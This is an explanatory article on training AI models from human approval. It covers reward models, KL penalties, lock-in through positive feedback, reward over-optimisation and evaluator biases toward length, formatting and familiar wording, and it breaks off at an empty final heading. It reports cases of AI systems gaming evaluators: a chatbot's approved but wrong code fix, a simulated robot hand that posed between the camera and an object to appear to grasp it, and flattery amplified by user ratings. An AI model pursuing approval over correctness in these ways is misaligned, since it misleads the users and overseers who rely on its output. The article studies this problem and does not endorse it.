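# Training AI on human approval: how the feedback loop improves output and how it can lock in whatever people reward

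## Approval, correctness and the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' output. People compare two answers or click thumbs up or thumbs down, and training then makes the kind of answer they liked more likely. The method became prominent with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers still use it to shape how chatbots write and behave.

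Suppose a bookkeeper's program for adding up invoices crashes because it can't read amounts with commas, such as "1,200", as numbers. She pastes the code into a chatbot and asks for a fix. The chatbot returns a version that skips any line it can't read, along with a clear and friendly explanation. The program now runs and shows a total, and she clicks thumbs-up. But the total is wrong because it leaves out every invoice with a comma in its amount.

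Her click is a sign of approval, which from here on means any sign that a person accepts or prefers an output, such as a rating, a comparison, a click or an accepted edit. An output is correct if it is true or does what it was meant to do, whatever anyone thinks of it. Approval and correctness usually coincide. The bookkeeper would have clicked thumbs-down if the program had kept crashing, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, notes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". The two diverge when the evaluator, the person who gives the verdict, cannot see the error or has no time to look for it. The developer receives only the click, which does not show whether the evaluator missed something. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth because the judgements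 come from people working under instructions and time pressure, who may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

### The loop, stage by stage

In the approval loop, people approve or reject a model's outputs, the developer trains the model on their verdicts, and people then judge the retrained model's outputs.

The training loop starts with a prompt, such as the bookkeeper's request. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Asked to repair the invoice program, the policy might strip out the commas, the correct fix, nine times in ten and skip the unreadable lines one time in ten. The developer draws one or more outputs from this distribution and shows them to an evaluator.

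The verdict can take several forms. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard one, in which a paid annotator sees two answers and marks a preference on a scale of, say, five or eight steps. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Ordinary users also give verdicts, by rating a single answer thumbs up or down or by choosing between two shown side by side. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to measure how a model is doing. In a code editor, the verdict may need no rating, since the programmer either accepts the suggested edit or discards it. This may be the most reliable signal of the three, but programmers sometimes accept an edit just to read it properly or to fix it by hand a minute later.

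Lambert points out that the answer people prefer in a comparison is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. Developers accept this because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, an assumption that goes back to early experiments on human preferences.

Training requires scores for more new outputs than people could judge, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would approve. Its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

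Approval enters the loop again at deployment. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a candidate model went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and safety checks, and then a trial with a small number of users. During the trial, the company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please users is therefore tested, in the last step before launch, on whether it pleases them. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the cycle can repeat quickly.

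Once the new model is out, people judge its outputs instead of its predecessor's. Developers want this because models differ in their phrasing, and Lambert reports that preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the outputs being judged come from the current version of the model or a close relative. Meta collected preference data this way for Llama 2 in 14 stages. As a side effect, whatever the last round made common fills the next round's comparisons.

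### From comparisons to scores

To turn "A beat B" into a number, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's.

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%, after which the curve flattens towards 100%. The reward model starts with poor scores, and training adjusts them to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is about 0.31 if the winner's score was one point higher than the loser's, and about 1.31 if it was one point lower.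 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A high score means that whoever supplied the comparisons would rank the output above other answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't measure quality in itself.

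Suppose that 73 out of 100 evaluators prefer the fix that skips lines because its explanation reads more smoothly. A reward model that fits their preferences perfectly will score this wrong fix one point above the right one. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. A better fitting method would not help either, because the model already predicts approval correctly.

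The formula also assumes that people's preferences can be ranked on a single scale. The slides of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* point out that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and run along several dimensions that the score reduces to one. They can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and its wide use supports this. But it models only what people prefer and has no term for what is correct.

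### The leash on the policy

A policy trained only to maximize the score can drift into outputs quite unlike anything the evaluators judged, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

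KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Researchers estimate it by sampling outputs from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the trained model than under the starting model. If a model once spread its answers evenly over four fixes and now spreads them evenly over only two of those, each remaining fix is twice as likely, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The KL penalty is largest where the trained model favours outputs that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

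The strength of the penalty, usually written β, determines the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs. Lambert derives the policy that best balances score against penalty. Its probability for each output is the starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and one output scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7.

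### Positive feedback

Under that rule, the line-skipping fix in the invoice example can become more common with each round. It begins at 10% of outputs and scores one point above the correct fix. After one full round with β at 1, its share is 23%. If the developer starts each new round from the latest model and evaluators' preferences stay the same, the share rises to 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94% over the next four rounds. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because real training never reaches the exact optimum and real evaluators change their minds.

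The fix gains 22 percentage points in the second round, compared with 13 in the first. People like it no more than before, but there is now more of it to multiply. Engineers call this positive feedback, meaning that a change in a system has effects that enlarge the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. "Positive" here refers to the direction of the effect, not to praise or merit. If the correct fix is instead the one that starts at 10% and evaluators prefer it, the same arithmetic takes it to 94%.

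The loop can therefore amplify a virtue or a fault, depending on what the evaluators can see. Other signals may counteract a fault, but it can grow when they weaken. OpenAI believes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after a set of changes had weakened the main reward signal that was holding it in check.

The result also depends on which reference model the developer chooses for the penalty. If the penalty in the example had always used the original model, the share would have stopped at 23%, no matter how many rounds followed. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the model before reinforcement learning, but that it can also be a later checkpoint. Moving the reference forward lets a model keep improving, but it removes the fixed limit on how far the model can drift from the original.

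### Three tests of lock-in

This kind of growth becomes lock-in only when a rewarded trait persists after the reason for it has gone, because later data, models or people now carry it. A model that still writes working code long after training is a success rather than a case of lock-in. Three questions can help distinguish lock-in from an ordinary response to reward.

*Does it outlast the reward?* The developer could rewrite the annotators' instructions so that the two fixes score the same. If each round starts from the last model, the wrong fix stays at 94%, because equal scores no longer favor it but don't favor the other fix either. If the penalty instead refers back to the original model, the wrong fix's share falls to 10% again, so the trait does not outlast the reward.

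In the example, training crowds out the alternative. At the start, a randomly drawn pair of outputs contains one fix of each kind 18% of the time. After ten rounds, that falls to less than 0.1%. Evaluators who have since learned to spot the missing invoices would rarely be able to use that skill to choose between answers, because both would almost always have the same fault.

How hard a trait is to reverse depends on how far it has spread. A company that has kept the old version of a model can restore it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Reversal is harder if later models have learned from the faulty model's outputs, and harder still if people have built their working habits around it.

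A trait can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A strong claim of lock-in needs evidence on all three.

### Human approval among today's training signals

Developers no longer rely on human approval alone to steer a model after its initial training on a huge body of text. The RLHF Book divides this later work, known as post-training, into three methods. Developers train the model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to instructions; on preferences, which includes RLHF; and with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as a method for tasks that demand factual correctness, such as mathematics and code.

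An automatic check that ran the repaired program on a file with a known total would have caught the bookkeeper's problem. The line-skipping fix would have failed, however well its explanation read. Such a check is still a proxy for correctness, because it covers only what somebody thought to test. The same fix would pass if the test file had no commas. Much of what people ask of chatbots, such as advice and prose, has no such check.

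The judgement may also come from another AI model. Human data is expensive, and Lambert puts budgets for it at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Many teams new to the method use AI judgements or ready-made reward models instead. This changes who approves the output but doesn't necessarily make the output more correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists annotators, experts, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of labels, and the choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. An AI judge that overlooks the missing invoices will reward the same error as the bookkeeper did.

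Large developers blend all of these. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals were based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. It said the relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves, but did not give the weights.

Disclosures from 2026 leave the same gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that paid workers still do "preference selection" and that the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a fixed rule. However, its description of the training data and process gives no proportions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool. It also names three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5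 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic training data, so the outputs of one generation do help train the next. The summary follows a form that covers content, and it does not mention ratings or reward signals.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much a click like the bookkeeper's now counts, or whether it reaches the reward model at all.

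## How training on approval improves answers, and where improvement stops

Companies publish little about what they do with users' clicks, but since 2017 researchers have run controlled experiments on how training on approval affects a model. In the simplest design, they train a reward model once and keep it fixed while they train the policy to score higher on it. The answers get better at first, then stop improving, and often get worse while the score keeps rising.

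### One round against a fixed reward model

To follow what happens as training pushes harder, it helps to rewrite the formula for the ideal policy in terms of the optimisation pressure, λ = 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty:

new probability = old probability × e^(λ × score) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Notation varies, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses β for the pressure itself and writes the multiplier as e^(β × reward). When λ is 0, the model doesn't change. As λ grows, probability shifts to the highest-scoring output until almost none is left for the others.

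Suppose the bookkeeper's chatbot has three possible fixes for the invoice program. One leaves the program crashing and scores 0. The correct one strips out the commas and scores 2. The third skips unreadable lines and scores 3, because evaluators like its explanation. The starting model produces these fixes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, in that order.

| Pressure λ | Still crashes | Strips commas (correct) | Skips lines | Average score |
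|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% | 24% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 12% | 46% | 42% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 29% | 70% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 2.9 |

The average score rises in every row. It has to, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the scores, which is never negative. Correctness follows a different path. An output's share grows while its score is above the current average and shrinks once the average has overtaken it. The correct fix scores 2, so its share peaks at 47% when the average reaches 2, which happens at a λ of about 0.83. Up to that point training mainly gets rid of crashing programs, and beyond it training mainly gets rid of correct ones. Yet the reward model in this example makes no mistakes about approval. (The same reasoning, put in terms of covariance, gives the condition under which flattery spreads.)

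Real training only approaches this ideal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a known reward function, so they could estimate the best possible policy and compare their trained model with it. After two million sampled outputs, the model still fell well short, though longer training closed most of the gap.

A developer can get a similar effect without training the policy. In best-of-N, the model generates N outputs and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With the three fixes above, best-of-4 selects the correct fix 53% of the time, but best-of-20 selects it only 12% of the time, because twenty outputs usually include a program that skips lines.

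The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and call an output's rank u. An output wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that multiplier over the winning outputs gives:

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula uses the natural logarithm and assumes that no two outputs tie. Ties, as among the three fixes, make the divergence smaller. The formula gives 0.64 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000, so the divergence from the starting model grows slowly, while the computation required grows in proportion to N.

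### What the early experiments measured

The modern experiments began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent trained on a reward model's predictions as new comparisons came in. The eight robot simulations and seven Atari games all had built-in scores that the agent never saw, so the researchers could use those scores to check whether the behavior people approved of was also correct.

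With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, human approval worked better than the same kind of learning on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. The evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent useful information that the score lacked.

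The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. There was no score for backflips, so the researchers could only judge the result by eye.

This can go wrong, as it did with another of the project's robots, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp objects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected solutions found by AI systems, describes the case. Evaluators watched the hand from a single camera angle, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding something it had not touched. OpenAI solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The behavior could develop without any plan to deceive, because positions that looked like a grasp earned approval and became more common, and hiding the object was easier to learn than the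 fine motor control of a real grasp.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the feedback at the start of training, with poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same volley over and over. The reward model had learned from the agent's early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal.

Language was harder because there was no hidden score to check against. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four outputs, and trained their summarising models on 60,000 such choices. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, skipping irrelevant opening lines. Annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people, though not to a crude method that copies an article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of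 accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators and researchers picked the same one of the four 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among the researchers themselves and 25% by chance.

In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to improve the human judgments themselves. They trained their annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked disagreements. Annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected some 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of a model trained on these comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries,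 the figure was 43%.

This measures approval, and some of that approval came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points, but the larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of its comparisons. Annotators also rated whether each statement in a summary appeared in the original post, and the models trained on feedback again scored better than those trained by imitation. These ratings come closer to measuring correctness, although they still depend on what the annotators noticed.

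Approval also proved a better target than ROUGE, the automatic measure researchers had long used to grade summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used their reward model.

Two larger projects followed in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) extended the method from summaries to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. The resulting models, InstructGPT, were the forerunners of ChatGPT. Annotators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A separate check of correctness used tasks where the answer should contain only information from a given text. The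 InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week with fresh comparisons. They again measured success mainly by approval, this time from crowdworkers chatting with the models, but they also ran standard tests with known answers, on which their larger models generally improved. In both projects, then, approval and correctness rose together at the levels of optimization they used.

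### Over-optimisation

While Christiano was at OpenAI, a team there accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model then ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story led there plausibly, but at least once the model broke off, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The reward model probably classified weddings as positive with more confidence than any other happy event, so a wedding scored highest however the story had begun. When a model is trained this hard, it gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring output.

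The online essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a summarising model that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained too far. The model used the same template for almost every request for advice, and the template included the misspelling "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise".

That summarising model came from an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Human annotators compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the annotators' preference for them fell further and further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries, an effect called over-optimisation.

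Human judgments are too expensive to map the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score, which they called the "gold" score, as the truth and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

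The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas describe how far the gold score stands above its starting value:

- best-of-N: d × (a − c × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − c × log d)

The number a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and c reflects how quickly the proxy becomes less useful as a guide. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

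For best-of-N, the slope of ad − cd² is a − 2cd, so the gain peaks at a²/(4c) when d = a/(2c). It falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws, and the whole gain is lost at a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion draws. The number of draws required keeps best-of-N users from reaching the worst of the curve. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts where the last one ended. Its gain peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

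Larger reward models had a smaller c, so the decline was gentler and the peak higher. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, while going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Policy size had little effect on where improvement stopped. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable model will exploit a flawed reward model sooner, since the team tested only two sizes, both small by current standards. They warned that stronger models might actively manipulate the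 proxy, and that the curves could then no longer hold.

The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. The researchers cautioned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons helps more. Suppose the developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If a and c stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra c × d × log k. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 × c × d. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, but it fits the experience with Pong and the practice of Bai and colleagues. New rounds reduce only the error that comes from moving too far from the data, not the error that a captures.

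The gold score in this experiment stands for the evaluator's approval. Training on a perfect copy of the gold model would have prevented the decline in that score. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as in the robot hand example. A developer who optimizes too hard therefore faces both errors, and measuring approval more accurately removes only the error in predicting approval.

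### Light and heavy tails

An imperfect proxy need not produce a decline. Suppose that each output's score is its true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. Picking the highest scores then selects partly for good outputs and partly for lucky ones. If quality and error both follow the normal distribution, the bell curve, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected quality of an output rises steadily with its score. The slope is

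variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but optimizing harder for it still raises quality.

The result depends on how rare large errors are. A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. An error of six standard deviations is so unlikely that a very high score almost always reflects some real quality as well. In a distribution with heavy tails, extreme errors are much more common, so a very high score is most likely to come from one enormous error, and the output is likely to be of ordinary quality.

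The table shows this difference in a small best-of-N calculation. It gives the winner's expected quality in standard deviations above the average. Quality is normally distributed in both cases. In the light-tailed case, the errors are also normally distributed, with the same spread as quality. The heavy-tailed case is a crude approximation in which 9,999 outputs in 10,000 get exactly the right score and the other one gets hundreds or thousands of points too many, whatever its quality.

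| N | KL divergence | Quality, light-tailed errors | Quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The reward model with rare, huge errors performs better up to N = 1,000, and it would probably look flawless on a random sample of a few hundred outputs. By N = 100,000, the search nearly always finds an output with one of these errors, and the output it selects is no better than one picked at random. Testing a reward model on typical outputs therefore reveals little about how it will behave under strong selection.

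Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. If one output in a trillion mistakenly gets a score of a million, a policy that raises its probability to one in a thousand gains 1,000 points of average score at a KL divergence of only about 0.02. The divergence is so small because the model behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If extreme scores of every size exist, outputs further out in the tail always offer a better trade-off between score and divergence, and the ideal solution with its e^(λ × score) no longer exists because Z would be infinite.

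Independent errors, however heavy their tails, can only bring quality back to the average. Quality falls below the starting point, as it did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, only if high scores go together with bad outputs. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline in their own curves. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy will then produce answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer is no longer better. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that quality declines more slowly with larger reward models, but their experiment did not isolate it from the effect of heavy tails.

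### How far more data moves the limit

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In 2026, however, Aouad and colleagues showed that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Both halves have an intuitive explanation when output quality is normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the comparisons can help find an output at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above it. The divergence also limits improvement, because a policy that has moved by K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. This is why the curves of Gao and colleagues look simplest when plotted against the square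 root of the divergence.

Because of the logarithm, further improvement takes many more comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about a fifth, even if every comparison is relevant to the question. As a rule of thumb, the formula also implies that developers should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If they allow less, they waste information, and if they allow more, they risk over-optimisation.

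Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a larger version of the 2022 experiment. A gold model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its judgments. For each reward model, the researchers found the highest gold score across values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. Log M did almost as well as its square root, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the slow growth is well established but its exact form is less certain. The growth followed the same pattern when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

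Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, produces the same rise and fall in answer quality. Aouad and colleagues note this finding in their review of earlier work.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons may not lead to the best policy if all the compared answers come from the starting model. They assume that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human preferences exactly. Such a model can't be accurate on every answer, and training makes it most accurate on those that appear most often in the data. As the policy changes, other answers become common, and the reward model is no longer the best fit for them. This does not contradict the rule of Aouad and colleagues, whose theory allows for a reward model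 that makes ideal use of its data, and in practice a developer may run into either limit.

Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. They periodically pause policy training and retrain the reward model on the original data, weighting each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce both answers than the starting model was. If each answer has become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. On a summarising task and a chatbot task, this beat both standard RLHF and a popular method that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

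The correction also has a limit, because its error bound grows with the largest weight. If the policy now favours answers that the starting model hardly ever gave, a handful of old comparisons get very large weights, and a few careless verdicts among them can skew the reward model. The developer then has to ask the evaluators to judge the new answers.

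## What people reward when they approve an answer

Evaluators respond to more than the correctness of those new answers, including some qualities that are much easier to see than an error in the content.

### Length and formatting

People usually pick the longer of two answers. MultiPref, a public dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. In 59% of the judgments, one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and *BA-DPO* (2026) calculates that the longer one wins 73% of these. That figure alone doesn't prove a bias toward length, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs.

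In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality in practising lawyers' choices between documents. An AI model wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was nearly always longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and asked the same lawyers to choose again. The share of choices favouring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

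A simple model splits this result in two. Suppose that quality adds Q to an even chance of winning, and that length adds L when the better document is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter:

50% + Q + L = 70.3%
50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L is then 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' apparent preference for quality was associated with length. The split is rough because only 12 lawyers took part. The longer version may also have been better than the weak original, in which case L includes some real quality.

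People's preference for longer answers is stronger in some datasets than in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines one in which the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

### Adjusting the leaderboards

Length and formatting also affect public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added terms for style to that formula:

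d = A's score − B's score + (weight × difference in length) + (weights × differences in formatting)

The statistical fit estimates the weights and the models' scores together, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style already predicts. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length raised the odds of winning by about 28%, compared with 2% to 3% each for headers, bold text and lists. After the adjustment, the top model stayed first, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

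A larger adjustment moved more models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Adjusting for 13 features of length, formatting and language moved 36 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places. But comparison with outside benchmarks did not show the adjusted ranking to be a better guide to the models' abilities. The adjustment can't distinguish padding from completeness, so it discounts both. The paper recommends publishing both rankings side by side.

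In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, people voted on the results, and each agent then had three days to improve its chatbot using the votes. The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. The chatbot that gained most saw its median answer grow from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. After adjusting for length and formatting, its rating was 207 points behind a reference model before the extra training and 35 points behind afterwards, so the change probably wasn't just padding. However, benchmark scores barely changed across the ten chatbots.

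### Enthusiasm and confidence

*compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French site, warns that confident answers may beat cautious ones that are just as informative. In 2025 Arena measured a related trait, enthusiasm, by having an AI model label the tone of chatbot replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok 3 dropped and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

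A chatbot can sound enthusiastic without sounding confident, for example when it cheerfully admits doubt. Part of the 64% may reflect what the replies said rather than their tone, because a chatbot that can't help with a request is unlikely to sound enthusiastic. Warmth can also turn into agreement with the user, which people reward too.

### Familiar wording

People find familiar text easier to read, and they tend to take that ease as a sign of quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for familiar text typicality bias. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, which has only learned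 to predict text, gave to its wording.

They then fitted this formula:

score = true quality + α × log(base model's probability)

If typical wording made no difference, α would be zero. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Some of this preference may be deserved, because the more conventional of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

Typicality bias narrows a model's range. In the formula for the ideal policy, a score of α × log(probability) multiplies each output's probability by that same probability raised to the power α/β. The result is:

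new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

An exponent above 1 makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. For example, a base model might know five equally funny jokes about coffee and tell one of them 40% of the time and the others 15% each. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 3, and training raises the favourite's share to 83%. A second round that starts from the new model raises it to 97%. No evaluator voted for this outcome, since each compared two jokes and couldn't see that everyone else was getting the same one. The French voters favoured answers with a more varied vocabulary, but that doesn't make the answers differ more from one another.

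The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Comparison with base models suggested that post-training was the source. Typicality bias is probably not the only cause, because *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that the collapse widens at every stage of post-training, including some that often involve no human preferences.

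Much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking the model for five jokes and their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers works about as well.

### Time and knowledge

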